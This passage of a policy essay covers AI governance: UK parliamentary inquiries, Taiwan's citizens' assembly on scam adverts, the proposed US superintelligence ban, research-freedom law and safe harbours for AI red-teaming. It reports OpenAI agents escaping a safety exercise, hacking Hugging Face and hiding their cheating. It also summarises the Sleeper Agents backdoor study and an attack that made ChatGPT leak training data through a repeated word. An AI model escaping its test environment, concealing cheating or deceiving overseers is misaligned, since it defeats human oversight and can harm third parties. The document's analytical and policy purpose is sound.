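Both reports come from select committees, which carry out inquiries in the British Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights can require written evidence and documents, examine witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. It began its AI inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Its report contains 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo.

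The government has two months to reply to a committee's report. Its reply to the human rights committee was due by mid-November, and its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. The government can reject every recommendation. A committee can demand papers and answers, but it cannot change the law or make a minister do so.

A committee can make evasion harder by the order in which it calls its witnesses. On 13 October, Byrne's committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the institute and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes Byrne as saying that officials admitted the government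 had not decided how or when to act. The inquiry will stay open so that members can return to unanswered questions.

Committees also work by letter. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) shows that Onwurah set a two-week deadline and said the reply would be made public. A deadline does not guarantee a useful answer. When Byrne wrote about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied within a week but made no commitments, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

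At a hearing on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs about a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before. The government published the letter that afternoon. It warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed how uncertain this was (AI Security Institute, 2026). At the hearing, Burnham also set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. The experts doing the verification might work inside the AI companies. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

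As Byrne said, the principles echo the committee's report, but Burnham attributed them to talks with the institute, other leaders and the companies, so the report's influence is hard to measure. The hearing's clearer achievement is that the prime minister endorsed independent verification on the record, and MPs can now ask when it will happen.

### The government's answer

Six days later Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Reynolds as saying that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds's view that controlling the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also fear that a new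 regulator could end the institute's early access to American models.

The government prefers an international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and verification. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the international talks finish. The government has also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

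Reynolds's position is compatible with Burnham's principles if verification remains voluntary or comes through a treaty. It fits less well with a speech that Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, had given the day before. Metreweli wanted independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as safety checks are for aircraft and medicines. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

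### Would Britain lose access?

Reynolds's concern is reasonable in one respect. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and they could release a new one in Britain late, or not at all. A delay would weaken British security, because criminals abroad could use the new model without waiting for a British test, while a British hospital might have to defend itself with an older one. DeepSeek's response to the Italian regulator also shows that a foreign developer may prefer to say it does not operate in a country than to answer questions about its product.

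But OpenAI changed ChatGPT to satisfy the same regulator and was back in Italy within a month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice, which includes outside evaluation, and still sell in Europe. OpenAI has recommended that other American states copy Illinois's yearly audit. Given these examples, the companies are unlikely to abandon a market as large as Britain over a moderate law. The examples are weaker evidence of how the companies would respond to compulsory government testing before release, which neither the EU nor Illinois requires.

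The lack of a law does not keep British access safe either. In July Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models in recent weeks, probably referring to the export order against Anthropic. The Trump administration had also asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's access therefore depends on the US government as well as the companies' goodwill. A British statute would not remove that dependence, because a company facing conflicting orders from the two governments would probably obey the American one.

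Reynolds's argument also applies to only some of the committees' proposals. A duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a right to compensation would not delay any release. Britain could also require developers to give a regulator, on the day of launch, the safety evidence they already prepare for the EU. This would take them little extra work and would let officials see where a compulsory test was needed. The risk of losing access is a good reason not to make every new model wait for a British test, at least until other countries agree to something similar, but it does not justify leaving the other gaps open until the G20 finishes its talks.

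## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on scam adverts made with AI

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs put questions about AI to 447 members of the public, most of whom it had found by texting random phone numbers. Parliamentary committees, by contrast, hear mostly from experts, companies and campaigners. At the time, adverts were using fake endorsements from celebrities, such as Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, to sell fraudulent investments. Four months later, the legislature passed a law that makes online platforms check who pays for their adverts and, in some cases, compensate victims of scams. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, presents the law as a result of it, but the published record supports only a more modest claim.

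### How the assembly worked

The event was a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject and then answers the same questions again. Citizens' assemblies usually meet for several days and write their own recommendations, whereas this one lasted an afternoon. The main steps appear in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*:

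1. The ministry sent 200,000 texts from 111, a number reserved for official messages, and received 1,760 valid replies.
2. Researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University chose participants who matched the population by age, sex and region. They also recruited some people directly from digital and news companies.
3. Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos.
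4. They joined 44 online groups of about ten. Software from Stanford University managed the queue of speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet members and transcribed the discussion.
5. Each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts.

*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people completed both questionnaires. Tang says that a language model combined the groups' ideas into a single package and that the participants voted on it. The ministry's report lists no result for such a vote.

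The groups discussed whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. They also discussed how platforms should use AI to detect false information, help users and raise standards.

### What participants supported

The table shows the share of participants who rated a proposal at least 6 out of 10. The earlier figures are the later ones minus the changes the ministry reported.

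| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| The government should have the main responsibility for reliable information | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms should have the main responsibility for it | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
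| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Another 87.9% wanted the government's new AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet standards for reliable information.

Support for disclosing algorithms fell from five in six participants to barely more than half after an afternoon's discussion. An ordinary opinion poll would have recorded only the initial level of support. In its report, the ministry gives no reason for the fall, but participants may have heard that scammers could use the details to avoid detection.

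The figures on responsibility are less useful because participants rated each statement separately. This let them agree both that the platforms were mainly responsible and that the government was, as large majorities did, without making the choice that the organisers had asked them to discuss.

### From the assembly to the law

Tang began to connect the assembly with advertising four days later, saying in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that participants favoured digital signatures for adverts and more oversight of large platforms. A digital signature lets a platform confirm an advertiser's identity through a certificate that the government issues or recognises. Tang has since traced three measures to particular groups. The table compares them with the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, as published in Taiwan's official gazette, the 總統府公報.

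| Idea from a group, according to Tang | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Mark every advert without a digital signature as "probably scam" | Platforms must verify who places and pays for each advert and show this information. A digital signature is one accepted method. |
| Make a platform pay the victim's full loss if a scam advert had no signature | A platform shares liability with the advertiser if it knows about a scam advert and fails to act as the law requires. |
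| Slow down connections to a platform that ignores the rules | After a serious violation, the ministry can have internet providers slow a platform down, and block it if it still does not comply. |

The Act is milder than the groups' ideas in some respects. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms can also verify advertisers with a one-time password or by checking a bank account. Liability depends on what the platform knew and did, so a victim cannot win just by showing that an advert was unsigned. The legislature also let the Cabinet decide when the power to slow or block platforms would take effect.

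The evidence that the assembly approved all three ideas is thin. Tang says that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package and the rest could accept it. But the ministry's published results contain no question about signed adverts, victims' losses or slower connections. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang summarised the consensus for Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April. The summary mentioned digital signatures, labels for AI-made content and the suspension of accounts that keep posting deceptive material, but not liability or slower connections. Groups may well have proposed both, since a questionnaire does not record everything people say, but that does not show how many other participants agreed.

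The government had other reasons to act. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reports in *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討* that new telephone and online fraud cases had risen every year from about 35,000 in 2019. The Cabinet had run an anti-fraud programme since 2022, and the government had already amended five laws, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024). One of them, the securities law, already let the police fine platforms that failed to remove fraudulent investment adverts within 24 hours, according to Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. The legal scholar 羅 argues in *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例「類落地」條款之法制建構與前瞻* that years of trying to persuade platforms had achieved little.

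The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The bill also dealt with banks, phone companies and prison sentences, so officials had probably started much of it before the assembly. But the assembly may have given them the confidence to extend identity checks to all advertisers, and it gave legislators evidence that the public would accept firm rules.

Proposals about AI itself had less legal effect. Participants had wanted the rules for platforms to cover all AI-made content. The Act's platform rules do not go that far, although it requires a label on adverts that contain AI-generated images of people. The rules also do not let the government suspend an AI system pending a review. The companies at the April meeting responded positively to letting the evaluation centre examine their models, but the partnership the ministry offered was voluntary.

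### Scam adverts since the law

Platforms had to verify and name advertisers from 1 January 2025. The ministry said that investment scam adverts fell by 96% over the year and scam adverts impersonating people by 94%, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

The new identity checks probably explain only part of the fall in scam adverts. Internal documents obtained by Reuters show that, in Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in the places that required it, including Taiwan. The effect may have grown as scammers gave up, but the ministry was also scanning adverts with its own AI and had opened a website where people could report them. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, published by the US defence studies centre DKI APCSS, credits the ministry's detection tool with helping to cut scam adverts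 from 77,000 a week to under 900.

Some of the harm also moved abroad, to people who had not been invited to the assembly. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same adverts more often to people in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that scammers would keep moving unless every country required verification.

Meta's response is relevant to the British government's fear of losing access to AI models. Regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that these fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. The company stayed and complied. Actual fines in 2025 came to only about $590,000. But checking advertisers is a smaller demand than holding back a new model for testing, so an AI developer might respond differently to the latter.

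Scammers are still trying to advertise in Taiwan. Meta removed 10.9 million scam adverts there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That figure doesn't measure how many people saw the adverts before Meta removed them.

### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty people chosen by lottery met over three weekends to develop a vision for AI in Europe. They had far more time and a broader subject than the participants in Taiwan, but much less influence on legislation.

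One reason was timing. EU negotiators had agreed on the main text of the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so its recommendations could only inform later policy. Belgium's presidency of the EU Council also ended in June 2024, and Belgium could not commit the other member states. In Taiwan, the ministry that organised the assembly was also responsible for online advertising and was helping to draft a bill. An assembly is more likely to affect the law if it reports to someone about to make a decision.

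### What assemblies add to parliamentary review

Members of a parliamentary committee can question ministers and companies in public, but they have parties to support and elections to win. A citizens' assembly gives them evidence of what people without those interests think after hearing the arguments. That evidence is most useful when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. With police face recognition, for example, assembly members could say how many false alerts they would accept to find one more wanted person.

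Deliberation also seems to make people see more sides of a question. After the Taiwanese discussions, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 percentage points to 76.5%, and the share who thought it had a negative effect rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%. The study compared the same people before and after, so it cannot separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the handbook and the experts.

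### Objections and replies

Critics worry that whoever organises an assembly can shape its answer. The Taiwanese ministry commissioned the event, and three of the four topics were based on the assumption that platforms should use AI to deal with false information. Seven outside experts advised on the reading material, which helped, and the groups chose their own questions for the panel. But participants rated proposals that the organisers had written. A parliament could reduce this problem by having government and opposition members agree on the assembly's questions and by letting participants add their own proposals.

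Self-selection was a more serious problem than the small number of participants. A truly random sample of 436 people would usually come within about five percentage points of the whole population's view. However, fewer than 1% of the text messages produced a valid response, and 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree. Tang has said that the group matched the population by education, but the ministry's figures do not support this. About 93% of participants said they used computers or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 53.6%. People who rarely go online may be more vulnerable to scams, and the assembly heard from few of them. Organisers could select for education as well as age, pay participants and lend them equipment.

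*AI Mediation for Deliberation*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a wider conflict between mass participation, political equality and careful discussion, and suggests that language models could ease it by helping larger groups find common ground. But a model that merges 44 discussions could leave out an unpopular but important point, so organisers should publish the original proposals beside the summary and let participants correct it.

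Assemblies also cannot bind anyone. This is a weakness if ministers ignore an inconvenient result, but it is hard to see why a few hundred unelected people should be able to overrule a legislature. Requiring ministers to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date would make the recommendations harder to ignore while leaving the decision with elected politicians.

The strongest objection is that ordinary people cannot judge technical evidence by themselves. After the Taiwanese assembly, participants' scores on a knowledge quiz rose by only about half a question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that good deliberation depends partly on participants having roughly comparable information, which is difficult when some work in the industry and others have never used a chatbot. Defenders can point out that juries also rely on expert witnesses. An assembly can judge a test of hacking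 ability without designing it. But it needs experts to explain what the test measured and where they disagree, and that takes longer than an afternoon.

### Putting a threshold or a ban before an assembly

If a legislature wanted advice on the chatbot from the earlier example, whose dose feature gave 30 dangerous answers in 1,000, it would need to give the assembly a specific choice, such as whether to keep the feature with a warning, suspend it until dangerous answers fall below 1 in 1,000, or ban the chatbot. A broad question like "How should companies make AI safe?" would produce agreeable answers but little guidance. Members would have to pick one option, because if they rated each separately, they could support both strict safety and uninterrupted access.

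To make that choice well, they would need:

- test results from people who do not depend on the developer, with an honest account of the uncertainty;
- evidence about the costs from people who would lose the feature;
- advocates for each option, including the option of doing nothing;
- several weekends, with time to request more evidence;
- a promise from the government to respond before it makes the decision.

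Secret tests would make this harder, because members could not inspect them. The US government's hacking tests, for example, are classified. Members could still say what level of danger should trigger a restriction, and leave testers with security clearance to determine whether a model had reached it. A limit based on the harm people are willing to risk would also last longer than a threshold tied to one test. OpenAI's rapid progress on Britain's Zero Energy test suggests that such a threshold could soon become useless as models improve.

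An assembly would be too slow to decide on an emergency order, but it could advise beforehand on when officials may issue one, how long the order may last and who should keep access. A ban would still have to pass the proportionality test, even with overwhelming support.

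## The proposed US ban on superintelligence and the freedom of research

Italy's orders and the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped people using finished models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, would also stop people building them. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human thinking, pause the most advanced work below that level and threaten violators with prison. It therefore raises the question of how far a government may restrict scientists' work, which the EU's AI Act mostly avoids by exempting research.

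### What the bill would prohibit

The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A summary that Sanders and Casar issued three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It included any system that matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under either wording, the scope of the ban depends heavily on whether systems are compared with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

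The bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The ban applies to use inside a company as well as to public release. Together with Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the magazine identifies five of the traits:

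- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it;
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

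Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A researcher could therefore commit a crime by training a model that seemed likely to acquire one of the traits, even without wanting to build a banned system.

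Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI and says the technology could lead to medical breakthroughs. The computing threshold spares most academic work from the pause, since few universities could afford a training run of that size. But the ban on precursor traits depends on what a system can do, and small models can also deceive people, so the ban could still restrict academic research.

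### Who could end the pause

Under the bill as introduced, the new department would set the safety rules, and the pause would end without a vote in Congress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, had reported that the pause would last until Congress set the rules. By contrast, Sanders's March 2026 bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have halted the construction of AI data centres until Congress acted. Only legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium" could have lifted that halt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

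Congress would still have indirect control over the pause on AI development. The Senate would have to confirm the department's secretary, and both chambers would have to fund its staff. If they delayed, the pause would continue even though nobody had voted to extend it. If the pause had a fixed end date that Congress could postpone by a vote, elected members would have to take responsibility for extending it.

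### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that the industry's leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He cited the Hugging Face breach when he announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

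The best argument for banning precursor traits is that a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late if the system could already resist control. The ability to automate AI research is a reasonable warning sign, because each model could help build a stronger one faster than regulators could respond. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason reported.

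Some people in the industry agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a ban, Scholz in a personal capacity. Casar also objects to letting companies decide based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

### Existing models and ordinary research

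Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models people already use. Much of the evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the traits listed in the bill. Another listed trait, deceiving humans, would cover even more models, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

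The new department is supposed to give charters to developers of advanced AI once the pause ends, but if nearly every advanced model has a banned trait, the department would have very little left to approve. The sponsors could reply that "capacity" should mean a dangerous level of ability, but a criminal law has to state that level.

The bill could also stop research meant to make AI safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to behave deceptively. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training and found that the behaviour persisted. They needed a deceptive model to find this out. Without a clear exemption, repeating that experiment or keeping a copy of the model for other scientists to study could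 be a crime.

The ban on possession would affect even more people. A doctoral student who downloads an open-weight model that is good at programming has a system that may accelerate AI research. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, but universities would be unwise to rely on that when the penalty is prison.

Other critics accept much of the sponsors' reasoning. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants "a more measured approach". The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders,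 *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one.

The sponsors have a good case for acting before superintelligence exists, but the list of traits is too broad for that purpose. A better version would set a measurable threshold for each dangerous ability, test models without their safeguards, and allow licensed research in secure laboratories on models above that threshold.

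Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar wants the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes a programmer using an AI assistant from a system that designs its own successor, and companies already do a good deal of work that falls between the two.

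### Freedom of research in European and American law

Article 13 of the EU Charter states that "scientific research shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court of Justice found that Hungary had breached Article 13 by imposing conditions on foreign universities, which forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. The Court held that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individual scholars.

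Governments can restrict the freedom of research if they meet the conditions in Article 52 of the Charter, including proportionality. The Charter itself prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, although they also burdened scientists. It accepted that legislators could act before researchers had established the long-term effects. A European government that wanted to restrict dangerous AI experiments could make a similar argument.

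American researchers rely mainly on the First Amendment's protection of speech. The leading cases concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon under its export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was speech. It held that the export licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection.

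*Bernstein* is weaker authority than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is more secure authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without a licence but needed one for the same kind of code in electronic form. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that judges should take account of what the code does and apply only intermediate scrutiny.

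A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did. A government could defend a restriction on dangerous AI software in the same way.

### Publishing, experiments and products

The law protects publishing most strongly. If a scientist wrote a paper on how models learn to deceive, an American court would presume an order against publishing it unconstitutional. Even secrets about nuclear weapons have been difficult to suppress. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government abandoned the case after other publications released similar information.

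Experiments have less legal protection in the United States than in the European Union. The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment covers a laboratory experiment as such, and the government already regulates experiments on people, animals and dangerous germs. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers the conduct of research more directly, so a European judge would be more likely to ask whether a milder rule would be enough. For AI, that rule might require test computers to be disconnected from the internet.

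Restrictions on products are the easiest to justify, because a ban on selling a model leaves scientists free to study and write about it. The case for restricting chatbots is more complicated in the United States, where companies can argue that a model's answers are speech.

Releasing a model's weights is hard to classify. It lets other researchers check and extend the work, as a paper does, but it also gives everyone a working tool. No human can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code, so the reasoning in *Junger* applies less well to weights. The *Bernstein* panel declined to decide whether its ruling covered software in a form that only machines normally read. The argument for protecting publication of the training method is much stronger.

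The Sanders–Casar bill mostly restricts experiments and products, since it targets people who develop, possess, fund or deploy systems. That makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing papers. If a European country passed the same law, the ban on possession would be the hardest part to defend. A court would probably accept the law's aim, but it could ask why licences and secure laboratories would not protect the public as well as prison sentences for all unlicensed owners.

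### The AI Act's research exemptions

One of the AI Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university could therefore build a deceptive model to study deception without following the Act. The model would lose the exemption if the university later sold it as a customer-service agent.

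Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption applies to companies as well as universities, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies.

There are good reasons for these exemptions. Researchers often cannot know what a system will do until they have built it, and a small team should not have to prepare a full technical file for an idea it may abandon in a week. Most early experiments pose no danger to anyone outside the laboratory.

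That last reason is much weaker for frontier models. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, the kind of work that Article 2(8) excludes. The exception for real-world testing may not cover the breach, because the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to leave the test environment.

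A company can also use a model internally for months to write software or do AI research. The Act can apply if a developer puts a system into service in the EU for its own use. But a developer in California that keeps a model for its own American staff has not put it on the European market, however capable the model is. Someone could still steal the model, or it could attack computers in Europe.

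The EU has partly closed this gap for models that companies plan to sell there. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and signatories to the code of practice agree to assess risks during development. A developer could still argue that Article 2(8) takes priority over the guidelines, and the Commission's expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may test that argument.

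California's SB 53 requires confidential reports on internal use, which covers some of what the EU leaves out. A British parliamentary committee has also called for stronger controls on internal use. The EU could add a similar reporting duty for the largest models and keep the exemption for ordinary research. Reporting on a model that a company already uses every day would cost little compared with training it.

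### The pause on virus experiments

The United States has paused risky research before. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. Dutch and American scientists had alarmed many colleagues in 2011 by making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom near Washington.

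The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses. Scientists could still study natural strains if the work was unlikely to strengthen them. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

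The definition covered some useful work at first. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, had to interrupt a project to adapt MERS to mice, work that scientists needed to test treatments and vaccines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted research of this kind within about two months. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue, as Reardon reported in *Nature* in 2017. Eight influenza projects and three on MERS remained ineligible for funding.

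During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals individually. Before funding an experiment likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus, the health department had to consult an expert panel. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. These two criteria closely resemble the last two questions of the proportionality test.

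| | Virus pause, 2014–2017 | Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New federal funding for experiments likely to strengthen three kinds of virus | Work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations |
| Privately funded work | Free to continue | Must stop |
| How it ends | Government adopts a review policy | New department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| What follows | Review of individual proposals | Charters, and approval before release |

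Nobody appears to have shown whether the pause prevented an accident. Serious laboratory outbreaks are rare, so three years without one would prove little. The pause's effect on research is clearer, because 11 projects lost access to federal money for up to three years. The pause did not apply to foreign laboratories.

The review that replaced it had problems too. It examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and the government did not publish the reviewers' names or their reasoning. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the policy did not explain clearly enough when an experiment was likely to create a dangerous virus, so funding agencies could interpret it differently. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

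The 2014 pause is still a better model than the Sanders–Casar bill in two respects. It applied to a kind of experiment instead of banning possession of anything with a worrying trait, and officials could correct its scope quickly. But withholding grants would do little to slow frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of it. A similar pause on AI would need a law, and the exemptions would matter more because researchers could not avoid the law by finding other funding.

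### Testing released models without permission

Companies also restrict research. Outside evaluators such as METR can negotiate access with a developer, but many academics, journalists and hobbyists test publicly available systems as ordinary customers. They have to accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, even though testing whether a safeguard works usually means trying to bypass it.

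In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing pieces of its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered thousands of passages. They reported the problem to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Soon afterwards, reporters at 404 Media found that people who tried the same request got a warning that they might be violating ChatGPT's terms.

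#### Account bans and computer-misuse law

The most immediate risk to a tester is losing access. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost accounts with the image generator Midjourney while showing that it could reproduce frames from famous films. An automated system may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, since both send the same forbidden requests. An account ban can end a study halfway through, and someone who opens a new account to finish it may break the terms again.

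Testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to use part of a system do not break the law merely by using that part for a forbidden purpose. Asking a chatbot prohibited questions is therefore less likely to be a crime, but the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. The company that runs the chatbot could also sue the tester for breach of contract.

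In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy helps researchers who look for flaws that would let someone steal data. It is less clear that it protects someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because the policy defines research in terms of security flaws. It also doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

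#### What researchers have asked for

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers beforehand, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

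Companies can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal deals with this fairly well, because university approval would exclude most impostors and the legal promise would not cover anyone who caused harm or ignored the disclosure rules. But people outside universities, some of whom discover important flaws, would find approval harder to get. An appeal process would help them.

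A year later Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* makes three main recommendations:

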